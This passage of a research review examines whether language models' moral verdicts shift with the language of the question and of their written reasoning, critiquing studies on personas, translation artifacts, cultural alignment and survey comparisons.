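The paper also classes four of the nine models as sensitive to context, because the question language caused relatively more of their flips on the Chinese stories than on the Reddit ones. The classification depends on a cutoff of 0.8 for the ratio of reasoning flips to question flips. Three of the four models had ratios of 0.82 to 0.84 on the Reddit stories, so a small change was enough to reclassify them.

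### Did the models follow the instruction?

The reasoning effect is hard to interpret if a model ignores the instruction about which language to reason in. Li and colleagues found that models told to reason in Chinese about an English story did so 98 to 100 percent of the time. They were less reliable when told to reason in English about a Chinese story. Six models did so at least 94 percent of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 did so only about three-quarters of the time. Ernie did so for 37 percent of the translated Reddit stories and none of those originally in Chinese.

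| Models | Question effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six that usually complied | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Three that often did not | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

Among the models that complied with the instruction, the language of the reasoning still has a larger effect than the language of the question, but only by about half. Oddly, the reasoning effect is twice as large among the models that often ignored the instruction. If the language of the reasoning caused the effect, ignoring the instruction should have weakened it.

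Ernie's results on the Chinese stories suggest another cause. It never reasoned about them in English, yet 43.6 percent of its verdicts were harsh when it was told to use English, compared with 31.5 percent when it was told to use Chinese. The language of the reasoning can't explain this 12-point gap if it was the same in both cases. The instruction also set the language of the short explanation that accompanied the verdict and described the model as a native speaker of that language. Li and colleagues therefore measured the effect of an instruction that can change several things at once, although they call it the effect of reasoning language.

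Other models are worse at following such instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked eight models to think in the language of the question. For Bengali and Yoruba, a fifth or less of the reasoning was in that language. The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the reasoning in the question's language and left the model to continue. Much more of the reasoning was then in the right language, but the answers were often less accurate. On general-knowledge questions in Swahili, the share of Qwen3-14B's reasoning in Swahili rose from 2 to 96 percent, while the model's accuracy fell from 48 to 24 percent.

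A model could thus give a different moral verdict in a language just because it reasons badly in that language. This is less likely to explain the results for Chinese, which many of these models handle well. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in Chinese fell by only one point after the researchers intervened, although two-thirds of its reasoning was already in Chinese.

### Shorter reasoning in Chinese

The Chinese reasoning in Li and colleagues' experiment was about a quarter as long as the English, measured in characters. Lenient verdicts also tended to come with shorter rationales. The models may therefore have given lenient verdicts in Chinese because their reasoning included less about what the writer had done wrong.

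However, character counts are a poor way to compare the length of English and Chinese reasoning. The English word "responsibility" has 14 letters, while its Chinese equivalent, 责任, has two characters, so much of the difference in length may come from the writing system. Leniency could also be the cause of shorter reasoning rather than its result, since it takes fewer words to say that someone did nothing wrong than to explain what they did wrong. A better test would compare verdicts only where the English and Chinese reasoning contained a similar number of steps.

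### A language or a native speaker?

The instruction to reason in Chinese began "You are a native Chinese speaker". This gives the model a persona, which may come with its own moral views. In one Reddit story, a couple has moved in with the wife's sister after losing their apartment to medical debt, and the sister asks them to stop showering together. A model working entirely in English called the request an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese it sided with the sister, partly because "shared bathing can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". The original post doesn't say that the family is Chinese. The model may have inferred this from the Chinese text or may have been answering in character.

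Li and colleagues tried to separate persona from language by testing three models on 30 stories. One prompt used the Chinese persona. Another asked for an answer in Chinese but told the model to apply the same ethical principles as in English. Both prompts flipped some of the verdicts given under the English prompt, but the second flipped fewer: 36.7 percent instead of 50 for Ernie, 25.0 instead of 28.6 for Qwen and 7.7 instead of 11.5 for Claude.

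These reductions seem to amount to about four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to show much about how the models differ. The second prompt also explicitly asked for consistency, in addition to removing the persona. The experiment suggests that some verdicts change even without a persona, but it can't show how much of the main result the persona explains.

The nuclear strategy game offers a comparison without a native-speaker persona, because its prompt casts the model only as a strategic advisor, whatever the language. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the English or Japanese prompt and added an order to write all its analysis in one of the two languages. The table shows how often it launched in 30 runs of each combination, in the version where it was already winning:

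| Launch rate | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese question | 80% | 7% |

Li and colleagues' formulas give a question effect of 21.5 points and a reasoning effect of 64.5 points. Reasoning language can therefore make a large difference without any mention of a native speaker, at least for one model in one game. But the instruction to reason in a particular language also matters. Without it, Claude's launch rate on the English prompt was 40 percent, about the same as when it was told to reason in Japanese. The gap between 93 and 37 percent may therefore be due more to the instruction to reason in English than to anything about Japanese.

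A larger study measured what a persona does on its own. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 requests for advice from an English-language forum, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They gave these to eight models in English and in translations into 12 other languages. In one condition the question stayed in English, but the prompt told the model that it was a native speaker of, say, Korean. The models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less direct approach. The table shows how often they chose confrontation, averaged over all 12 languages and over Chinese, Japanese and Korean alone:

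| Condition | All 12 languages | Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
|---|---|---|
| English question, no persona | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| English question, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 28.0% |
| Translated question, told to answer in English | 30.1% | 25.0% |
| Translated question, told to answer in that language | 28.8% | 23.0% |

On average, the persona lowered the rate of confrontation by 1.8 points, about a third of the 5.3-point drop from working in the other language. For the three East Asian languages, however, the persona lowered it by 6.1 points, more than half of the 11.1-point drop from using the language itself. A persona like the one Li and colleagues used could therefore plausibly account for a good part of the leniency they found in Chinese.

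Most of the drop appeared when the question was in the other language, even if the model had to answer in English. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the effect of the question's language has no consistent direction. But models in every condition gave their choice as a single English label, so the language of the answer could make little difference.

When the models wrote out their advice in full, the persona also produced more positive and friendly wording than the language did, but less concrete advice and less help in planning what to do. Won and Hu tried two other descriptions of a native speaker on a smaller set of questions, and the persona still led to more confrontation than the language did. They did not ask real speakers of the languages for their advice, so the study does not show whether either method matches what Koreans, for example, would recommend.

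### Written reasoning and the underlying computation

Even if a model writes its reasoning entirely in Chinese, its verdict may not come from that reasoning. The network may have reached an answer before it finished writing, or relied on associations that never appear in the text. Li and colleagues therefore claim to control only the language of the written reasoning, not the internal computation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for early answers, in problems with numerical answers, by cutting the reasoning off partway and asking for the answer at once.

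In the nuclear game, Claude's decisions did correlate with what it wrote in its reasoning. Touchent looked at the 30 English runs without an instruction about which language to reason in. Claude launched in only one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral vocabulary such as "genocide" or "civilians", compared with 11 of the other 17. Moral considerations may have led Claude not to launch, or it may have already been inclined not to launch and written about civilians to justify that choice.

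Li and colleagues measured how similar a model's English and Chinese reasoning was for the same story. Verdicts flipped between the two languages in 19.3 percent of all pairs and in 14.5 percent of the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning. This could mean that something other than the written reasoning affects the verdict. But the measure may mainly pick up shared subject matter, and arguments for and against the sister in the shower story would have most of their subject matter in common.

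Swapping the reasoning between languages is a stronger test. Zhao and colleagues gave models a question in one language and reasoning the models had written for the same question in another, then asked for the answer immediately. Even with identical reasoning, accuracy varied with the language of the question. They also cut the reasoning short or inserted errors to see whether the answer changed. Models relied on the written reasoning more in other languages than in English, and larger models relied on it less. Those questions had correct answers. For moral dilemmas, the equivalent test would be to attach a model's Chinese reasoning about a story to the English version and see whether the model still gave the lenient verdict.

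## Do the differences follow the speakers' culture?

According to the cultural explanation, text in a language reflects the moral views of the people who write it, so Arabic text contains more of the views common in Cairo and Riyadh than English text does. On this account, a model trained on Arabic text learns those views along with the vocabulary and grammar, and it expresses them when asked a question in Arabic because it is predicting how Arabic text would continue.

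Any of these steps could fail. People who write online may not be typical speakers of their language, and Vicario and colleagues point out that some of the text may be translated from another language. A model could also learn one set of views, mostly from English, and express it in every language.

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), which bears on the second step, examines how language models' answers about values change after further training on text in different languages. On average, only 14 percent of the changes were specific to one training language. But some of the text came from translations of the Bible and the Quran, which express much the same norms in any language, so the choice of language had little chance to affect the answers.

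### What the account predicts

If the account is right, a model's verdicts in a language should be closer to the judgments of that language's speakers than to other people's. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses survey data to test whether a model's answers in a language better fit the values of the countries where people speak it natively or American values.

There is also a weaker prediction, which is that switching to a language at least moves the verdicts toward its speakers. Suppose we ask whether it is acceptable to lie to protect a friend. These numbers are invented:

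| | Say it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| English speakers | 80% |
| Hindi speakers | 30% |
| Model in English | 78% |
| Model in Hindi | 65% |

The model's Hindi answer is 15 points from the English speakers' answer and 35 from the Hindi speakers', so the model fails the first test. It passes the second because its Hindi answer is 13 points closer to the Hindi speakers' than its English answer is.

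Poor comprehension could produce the same movement. A model that guessed on nearly half of the questions in Hindi would also drop from 78 percent to about 65. To rule this out, a researcher needs questions on which Hindi and English speakers favor the same answer, but Hindi speakers do so by a larger majority. Guessing would then move the model away from the Hindi speakers, while learned values would move it toward them.

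### Judgments from speakers of six languages

In the 2026 version of their study, Farid and colleagues compared models' verdicts with people's in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They tested 13 openly downloadable models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Two sets of dilemmas had human judgments from English sources, and a third had judgments from Chinese annotators. A fourth, UniMoral, has separate judgments from speakers of each of the six languages, so it comes closest to testing whether the differences follow the speakers' culture.

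The study measures agreement with weighted F1, a score that is 1 when the model always gives the human answer. On a question with two options that people choose equally often, guessing scores about 0.5. Always picking the same option scores about 0.33, because F1 is then two-thirds for that option and zero for the other. The models' average scores on UniMoral were:

| Language | Agreement with its own speakers |
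|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers in English far better than they matched Hindi speakers in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the human judgments can be the main explanation for the differences between languages.

The Chinese dilemmas seem to point the same way, but they are a poor test of whether models have an advantage in Chinese. The 13 models averaged 0.46 in Chinese and 0.52 in English. Each question asks whether a single action is permissible, so random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the actions were permissible. The average model did hardly better than chance in any of the six languages.

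### Are the native items comparable?

Only the judgments in UniMoral are native to each language, although Farid and colleagues describe the scenarios as native too. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), who built the collection, explain in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that they had a language model write new dilemmas in English, based on classic ones from psychology, and rephrase others from Reddit. They then translated all the dilemmas by machine and checked the translations by hand. The error is surprising because Kumar and Jurgens also co-authored the later study by Farid and colleagues. Because the scenarios were translated, UniMoral can't rule out translation as a cause of the differences between languages.

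Kumar and Jurgens report that people's choices split almost evenly between the two actions in every language, so imbalance in the answers is probably not the problem.

Difficulty is harder to judge. Three people judged each dilemma in each language, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. If 60 percent of Hindi speakers favor one action, the majority of three judges will favor it only about 65 percent of the time, so a model that always gave the typical Hindi speaker's view would be marked wrong on about a third of such dilemmas. If 80 percent favor the action, it would be marked wrong on about a tenth. Scores will therefore be lower in languages whose speakers disagree more. Kumar and Jurgens don't report how much the three judges agreed in each language.

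Still, disagreement among the judges can't explain most of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 in Arabic and 0.79 in Hindi, so scores that high are possible in both languages.

A better explanation for the Hindi average is that most of the models could not do the task in Hindi. Eleven of the 13 scored 0.35 or less, which is about the same as or worse than always choosing the same option. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.34 on UniMoral in Hindi. On English dilemmas translated into Hindi, it scored 0.93 on questions of justice and 0.13 on questions of duty. A moral outlook is unlikely to cause such a swing. The model may have misread the instructions or given answers that the researchers' software could not read. For one dilemma, the paper notes that there was no readable verdict in Hindi.

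Llama 3.3 70B shows almost no gap, with 0.72 in English, 0.76 in Arabic and 0.70 in Hindi. The gap was also small when Kumar and Jurgens tested three small models on their own data. Averaged over the kinds of information they gave the models, the scores were 0.58 in English, 0.53 in Arabic and 0.52 in Hindi. In that test the models had to predict one person's choice, which is harder and may have made the differences smaller.

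Russian is more informative because the models performed better in it. Their verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed on only 9 to 13 percent of the UniMoral dilemmas, yet their agreement with people was 18 points lower in Russian than in English. The change in verdicts is too small to cause that drop by itself. Unreadable answers may have lowered the Russian score. If they didn't, Russian speakers must have chosen differently from English speakers while the models gave nearly the same answers in both languages, the opposite of what the cultural account predicts.

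The most useful comparison would be whether a model's Hindi verdicts agree better with Hindi speakers than with English speakers. The same dilemmas exist in all six languages, so this could be checked, but Farid and colleagues report only the agreement with Hindi speakers. A low score in Hindi could therefore mean that the model has English speakers' values, or simply that it is bad at Hindi.

### Shared reasoning and traces of training text

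Farid and colleagues also looked at the reasons Qwen3.5-27B gave. They had another model score each explanation for ten ethical theories, and utilitarianism scored highest in every language except Hindi, where deontology did. These results don't match the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas very well. The Russian speakers leaned toward duty, while the model's reasoning in Russian was mostly about consequences.

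The similarity comes partly from the prompts. Some of them named a theory to apply, and one set told the model to choose whichever action led to the best overall well-being. A model that follows this instruction will sound utilitarian in all five languages. The Hindi exception comes from a model that did badly on several of the Hindi tests.

Farid and colleagues compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the moral foundations questionnaire scores of the people who had judged each dilemma. They found few links. Care predicted the models' choices in none of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. They read this as a sign that the models have not absorbed local values, but the test could hardly have shown otherwise. The models were given only the dilemma, and the scores belonged to whichever three people judged it. Even a model that had perfectly absorbed the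 values of Hindi speakers would have no reason to change its answer because a more caring person had judged the same dilemma.

The last part of the study searches the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a mostly English model, for exact phrases from the model's answers. About 3 percent of the text in its English answers appeared word for word in the documents the search returned, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Hardly any of the matching text was in the verdict itself, so the model was probably not copying verdicts.

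Where web addresses were available, 89 percent of the sources matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85 percent of those matched to Spanish answers were in Spanish. These figures give little support to the cultural account, because a Chinese phrase will nearly always match a Chinese page. The pages that matched most often included advertisements for essay-writing services and an article about a restaurant's design. For the Arabic answers, eight of the ten most frequently matched pages were in English, and most of those were about Middle Eastern politics. Because phrase matching only finds where a wording occurs, it can't show where the model learned that stealing is wrong.

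### Thirteen survey questions

Surveys allow a more direct comparison because they record what large samples of people in each country think. Vicario and colleagues used 13 questions, found in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, in which people rate how justifiable an action is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They gave the questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the surveys' own translations and averaged its ten answers to each question in each language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of survey interviews held in each language.

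They measured the moral distance between two countries, a and b, by comparing their average scores v on the n questions that both had answered:

d(a, b) = √[ (1/n) × Σ (v_a,i − v_b,i)² ]

If two countries differ by 2 points on every question, the distance between them is 2. Vicario and colleagues calculated each distance once from people's answers and once from the model's.

The model's answers varied between languages, but not in the way people's did. Western and other countries generally differed less in the model's answers than in people's, while countries within each group differed slightly more, unless they shared a language. The model's answers matched people's most closely in English-speaking and Western European countries. Languages with similar answers did not belong to the same families, and MultiTP's groups of languages also followed no obvious cultural lines.

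The pattern depends on the topic:

| Actions | Model compared with people in Western countries | Model compared with people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, fare dodging, cheating on taxes or benefits | Stricter | Stricter |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Similar | More permissive |
| Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | Mixed | More permissive |
| Political violence | Generally more permissive | Generally more permissive |

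The second row contradicts the paper's statement that the model is more restrictive than people outside the West on these questions. That statement must be a mistake, because the paper also reports that the model's scores cluster around those of Western countries, where people find these actions more acceptable. The paper also defines each difference as the survey score minus the model's score, so the negative differences it describes mean that the model scored higher. Under the same definition, the differences for bribery and cheating are positive, although the paper calls them negative. Their direction is still clear because the model's scores are close to the bottom of the scale.

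A cultural effect should be easiest to see in questions about sexuality and the family, since countries disagree about them so much. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) lists homosexuality and sex before marriage among the most divisive topics in two international surveys. The models it tested rated most topics as more acceptable than people did and understated the disagreement between countries. GPT-4o-mini's answers to such questions stayed near Western values even in the languages of countries with very different values.

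But this doesn't show that the model simply has Western values. It is stricter about fare dodging than people are, including people in the West, perhaps because developers train models not to encourage lawbreaking. Its answers about political violence are hard to explain by culture at all. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, yet the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did. This variation more likely comes from different translations of the question, or different ideas of what counts as political violence, than from the speakers' values.

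Vicario and colleagues tested one fairly old model, so newer ones may behave differently. They also don't report whether the model's answers were closer to Egyptians' in Arabic than in English, so the weaker prediction remains open.

### Signs of local values

The most obvious evidence for the cultural account would be lower acceptance of homosexuality and abortion when the questions are in Arabic. A large drop of this kind is unlikely in GPT-4o-mini, because its scores on this group of questions stayed near the Western range across languages. Other evidence is more favorable to the cultural account.

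Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the moral foundations questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages. GPT-4o-mini scored authority at 3.81 out of 5 in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese, compared with 3.59 in English, French, Russian and Spanish. This difference matches research that often finds more emphasis on authority in non-Western societies. The same research would lead us to expect higher scores for loyalty and purity, but both were lower in the first four languages. Aksoy counts Russian as a Western language, which is debatable.

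The other three models don't support the account, because they scored authority lower in the non-Western languages. Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo scored all six foundations lower, including care and equality. Speakers of Arabic and Japanese presumably don't value all six less, so these models probably just choose lower numbers on a rating scale in those languages.

For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the models with people who had taken the same questionnaire. The models' scores were closest to people's scores in English and furthest from them in Arabic and Japanese. Aksoy argues that the models do not impose English norms, because their scores differ between languages. That is true, but a model's scores can differ from those of English speakers without matching those of any other group.

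Advice about everyday conflicts offers some support. Won and Hu found that models advised confrontation less often in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This fits a common view of East Asian manners, but it could reflect a stereotype as easily as a norm. Farid and colleagues found that words associated with loyalty made models more likely to permit an action in Hindi but less likely to in English, Chinese and Russian. This fits research on community-minded values in South Asia, though these models' Hindi was often poor.

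In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested Arabic more closely. Their model, JEV, gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. They asked it 24 questions about values in English and Arabic, using eight set-ups for the request. Sometimes they told it to answer as one of 12 Saudis or 12 Americans, and sometimes they gave it no identity. The answers it gave as a Saudi differed from those it gave as an American in the same direction in all eight set-ups.

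Stating a nationality brought out national differences in this model's answers, but the differences were smaller in Arabic than in English, mainly because of the language of the questions. The model was imitating Saudis and Americans, so its answers can't show whether Arabic alone would move it toward Saudi values.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) compares what models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages with the values of each language's speakers. The models' neutral positions in two languages may be far apart on one topic, while on another the gap closes or reverses, so no language has a constant political lean. This is consistent with the cultural account, because a society may be conservative about the family and left-wing about healthcare.

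The evidence is mostly against the strong prediction. Models' answers tend to be closest to those of English speakers or Western publics, even when the question is in another language. A 2026 review, *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, cites a finding that a model's skill in many languages does not reliably predict how well it fits their speakers' values. The weaker prediction has some support, but only from a few models and questions, and nobody seems to have tested it with a good check for poor comprehension.

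### A language is not a country

All these tests require a choice about whose judgments a language should match, and for widely spoken languages there is no good answer. A question in Spanish doesn't reveal whether the person asking is in Madrid, Bogotá or Buenos Aires. If 30 percent of people in one Spanish-speaking country accept abortion and 70 percent do in another of the same size, the average is 50 percent, which describes neither country. *Clash of Languages* uses such averages, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. Countries may have quite different weights in a model's training text, since those with more writers and websites contribute more of it.

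In Vicario and colleagues' study, the surveys used only Spanish in Mexico, Argentina, Chile and nine other places in Latin America, so the model's answers are exactly the same for all twelve. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, where the interviews were in Arabic, also share a single set of answers. The model's answers therefore cannot reflect any moral difference between Lebanon and Libya.

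English causes a more serious problem because both Western and non-Western countries use it. It accounted for 86 percent of the interviews in Kenya and 55 percent in Nigeria. The model's score for Kenya is therefore mostly the same as its score for Britain, however different Kenyans and Britons are. This must account for some of the reported narrowing of the gap between the West and the rest of the world, but it can't explain the results for countries such as Japan or Iran, whose languages no Western country shares.

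The fit between a model and English speakers is ambiguous for the same reason. English text contains the views of Americans, but also those of the many people who write English as a foreign language and of Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans who write it in their own countries. A model that agrees with Americans in English matches one group of English speakers among many.

One solution is to vary the country and the language separately. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this with ten personal dilemmas in ten countries, changing the prompt's language in some conditions and naming the country in others. The study cannot vary the language for Nigeria, because it uses English as the local language there.

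Another way to test this is to compare countries that share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It separates Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish, and Britain, Kenya and the United States for English. If naming Kenya in an English prompt moves a model toward Kenyans' answers, the model contains information about Kenyan values that English alone did not bring out.

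## Do the differences come from translation?

If a model approves of a sacrifice in English but not in Hindi, the cause may be the translation rather than Hindi itself. A translation artifact is a change of verdict caused by the translation. The difference between English and Hindi is an artifact if the model would return to its English verdict once a skilled Hindi writer rewrote the dilemma more faithfully.

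### What translation can change

The most obvious danger is that translation changes the facts of the dilemma. In MultiTP, Jin and colleagues call some of the less fit characters "a large man" or "a large woman", and English readers understand "large" as a polite word for fat. The literal Spanish version, *un hombre grande*, can mean a tall man or, in parts of Latin America, an older one. Losing such hints might partly explain why Llama 3.1 70B favored fitter people in some languages and hardly at all in others, though nobody seems to have checked.

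Li and colleagues told their translation models to adapt the stories to Chinese culture where appropriate, and some facts seem to have changed. In one Reddit post, the writer bought a house "4 yrs ago". The Chinese version adds that this was "before marriage", which could matter in a quarrel about property. Another post mentions a sister-in-law who lives at home and whose mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, she is about sixty and "lies flat", slang for opting out of work and ambition. Her age may come from elsewhere in the post, but the slang makes her sound lazier.

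Translation can also change the force of small words such as "should". "Should I push the man?" might become *¿Debo empujar al hombre?*, which can also mean "Must I push the man?" Someone who thinks pushing him is the better choice, but not a duty, could answer yes in English and no in Spanish. Such wording can matter a lot even within one language. In Himmelreich's English tests, GPT-4o-mini almost never advised pushing the man but usually called it permissible. The Chinese instructions that Farid and colleagues used for dilemmas about duty have a similar problem. The English data contain "excuses", which anyone can offer, but the Chinese instructions ask whether a 豁免 (exemption) is reasonable, and an exemption usually comes from an authority.

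Register, the level of formality or roughness, is harder to preserve. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish, with instructions to turn "wtf" into *kurwa*, a strong swear word. A narrator who typed a mild abbreviation in English swears outright in Polish, and a model might judge her more harshly for it.

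A translation can also get the meaning and tone right but use phrases that no native speaker would choose. The text may then read more like an exam question than a request for advice, and the model may answer it that way. Typos in the original can make this worse. For example, the English opening of MultiTP's scenarios describes a car with "a sudden break failure". People will read this as "brake", but a translation program may not.

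Finally, translation can affect the answer itself. In MultiTP, models had to complete the words "it should save". Hindi puts the verb last, so a literal translation, *ise bachana chahie*, is already a full sentence. It can also mean that someone should save "it", presumably the car. Khandelwal and colleagues let the models answer in each language but translated the answers into English with Google Translate before extracting the verdicts. A "not" dropped in translation would reverse the verdict even if the model had understood the dilemma. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same instructions and the same "Y" or "N" answers throughout, changing only the story and the sentence about which language to think in.

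### Asking people who speak the language

The simplest check is to have native speakers read the translations, as Khandelwal and colleagues did for Hindi, Swahili, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The reviewers suggested stylistic changes to one or two words per dilemma and confirmed that the translations kept the original meaning. This makes serious mistranslation unlikely, but a reviewer could reasonably accept *¿Debo?* for "Should I?" even if a model answers the two differently.

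Two native Chinese speakers also approved a random sample of Li and colleagues' translations. They may not have seen the posts about the house and the sister-in-law, or may have considered the changes acceptable adaptations. Reviewers usually judge whether a translation is good, not whether it could change a verdict.

Jin and colleagues had 107 languages to check. They reviewed some translations in major languages themselves and posted a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants picked the language they knew best and rated 25 translations from 1 (none of the meaning conveyed) to 5 (all of it). In three days, and for about $10 in total, the researchers collected 169 responses covering 44 languages. Thirty-nine of the languages averaged at least 3. Here are some of the scores:

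| Language | Average score | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 5.00 | 1 |
| Swahili | 4.68 | 3 |
| English | 4.53 | 7 |
| Spanish | 4.49 | 16 |
| French | 4.03 | 3 |
| Hindi | 3.94 | 11 |
| Finnish | 2.70 | 1 |
| Polish | 2.26 | 1 |
| Amharic | 2.00 | 1 |

These scores reflect differences between the raters more than the quality of the translations. Eleven languages had only one response, and the Danish and Amharic raters gave every item the same score. The scores also imply that Google Translate is excellent in Swahili and poor in Polish, which is hard to believe. English shouldn't be in the results, because participants were supposed to choose another language. If the seven who chose it were comparing each English sentence with itself, they should have given only fives.

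The other 63 languages have no ratings. Jin and colleagues also found that translation scores were unrelated to a language's number of speakers (correlation 0.08). A more useful test would have been whether models gave more unusual verdicts in the languages with worse translations.

### Translating back

In back-translation, someone translates the new version back into the original language, and the researcher compares the result with the original text. Jin et al. and Khandelwal et al. both did this. The comparison should reveal if "a large man" has become a tall one, but the second translation can also hide a change made by the first. *¿Debo?* may come back as "Should I?", and a German translator's choice between the formal and informal "you" disappears in English, which has only one.

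Psychologists have long used back-translation for questionnaires. When Kumar and Jurgens collected their UniMoral judgments, they also gave participants two questionnaires about moral and cultural values. Both already existed in five of the six languages, and the researchers produced the Hindi versions by translation and back-translation. Even a carefully checked translation can affect scores. If the Hindi version uses *pavitra* for "pure", a word that also means "holy", religious participants may score higher on purity without caring more about it than English speakers do. Translation on either side can therefore distort a comparison between a model and a population. Costa and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because each language was native to one group of readers and foreign to the other.

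### Similarity scores

Researchers can check thousands of translations at once by having a model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then measure how closely the lists for two texts match, with 1 as the highest score.

Farid and colleagues used embeddings to compare dilemmas that models judged correctly in every language, those they judged wrongly in every language, and those they judged correctly only in the original. They plotted ten random dilemmas from each group, and the language versions of each dilemma clustered together. They conclude that translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between languages. But the plots show only that a dilemma is closer to its own translations than to other dilemmas. Replacing "may" with "must" in a translation would hardly move its point on the plot. Elsewhere in the paper,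 they acknowledge that an accurate translation can still lose moral connotations.

Good translations can also score too low. Li and colleagues give the example of "frenemy", which was translated as the Chinese slang term "plastic sister" and scored only 0.43, compared with averages of 0.71 for their Reddit stories and 0.79 for their Chinese stories.

The moral-foundation scores for the two versions of each story also correlated strongly (0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones), and the average difference was about 0.02 standard deviations. Li and colleagues compare this with an effect of more than 1.6 and argue that translation bias is far too small to matter. But the larger figure measures how much more lenient the models were than people, which is unrelated to translation. Translation can also make a narrator less sympathetic without changing the story's moral themes.

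Skórski's Polish posts averaged 0.89. Simple programs that Skórski trained to detect moral foundations in the posts did almost as well in Polish as in English, with a difference of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for detecting foundations such as loyalty in Polish posts, but less reassuring about verdicts, partly because a program trained on translated posts can learn to work around consistent distortions.

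In a sample of about 2,000 posts, Claude Sonnet found no problems in 94.6 percent of the translations, minor problems such as softened tone in 3.9 percent, and errors in 1.5 percent. The errors included reversed meanings and refusals to translate. Sonnet had also produced the translations, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

### A round trip for the verdict

A better use of back-translation is to give the returned text to the model and see whether its verdicts have changed. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas in three versions (the numbers are invented):

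| Version | Model approves of the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Original English | 60% |
| English translated into Hindi and back | 55% |
| Hindi | 44% |

The 5-point gap between the two English versions can't come from the model reading Hindi, because it read English both times. Translating the dilemmas into Hindi and back changed something that affected the verdict. However, that change may have happened in the translation back into English, in which case the Hindi text was fine. Ordinary rewording might also lower approval by 5 points, so the researcher should test an English paraphrase as well.

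The 11-point gap between the returned English and the Hindi would include any effect of language. It also reflects any faults in the Hindi text that disappeared in the translation back into English, such as an overly formal tone or a "must" that became "should" again. Poor comprehension of Hindi could contribute too. The 16-point difference therefore can't be split into 5 points from translation and 11 from language. Translation might explain more than 5 points if the back-translation repaired some of the damage, or fewer if it added some.

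Jin and colleagues and Khandelwal and colleagues had back-translated texts, but they report only how well those texts matched the originals. Asking the models to judge the back-translated texts would have taken little extra work.

### Changing the translator

If a shift comes from one translator's mistakes or tendencies, using a different translator should change the shift. Li and colleagues first translated the Reddit stories with the language model DeepSeek-R1. They then translated the stories again with Google Translate and repeated the experiment on eight of the nine models.

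The reasoning language still had the larger effect, 7.8 points compared with 3.4 for the question language. The ratio was 2.33, compared with 2.07 in the original experiment, or 2.52 for the same models and stories, which is the fairer comparison. Either way, the result doesn't seem to depend on DeepSeek's translations. But it is heavily influenced by Ernie, the model that often didn't follow instructions to reason in English, and without Ernie the new ratio is about 1.7.

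The overall shift toward leniency held up less well. When both the question and the reasoning changed from English to Chinese, harsh verdicts fell by 5.6 points with the original translations but by only 2.6 with Google's. Li and colleagues describe the new result as close to the old one, although it is less than half as large. The confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from about zero to 7.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance, or the choice of translator could account for the whole original shift.

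Testing several translation programs can't reveal a mistake they all make. For example, they might all translate "a large man" as "a tall man". Dilemmas written in the target language avoid this risk, but then the Hindi and English dilemmas are about different things. UniMoral doesn't avoid the risk, because its dilemmas are translations.

To separate the effect of language from that of translation, researchers can start with original dilemmas in both languages and translate each set into the other. Li and colleagues' two datasets roughly follow this design. For the Chinese stories, 12 of the 13 models were more lenient in the original Chinese than in the English translation, the opposite of what we would expect if models were simply more lenient toward translated text.

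### How much translation can explain

Translating the dilemma can't explain a change of verdict when the model reads the same text both times. On the original Chinese stories, eight of the nine models in Li and colleagues' study gave fewer harsh verdicts when told to reason in Chinese instead of English, and the average rate fell from 32.6 percent to 29.7 percent. This drop must come from the instruction or from the reasoning that followed it.

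The smaller effect of the question language, about 3.5 points, could be mostly or entirely an artifact of translation. It had no consistent direction across models, as one might expect if it came from many small changes in wording. Models often react differently to the same rewording even in English, which weakens Li and colleagues' objection that a flawed translation should affect all models alike.

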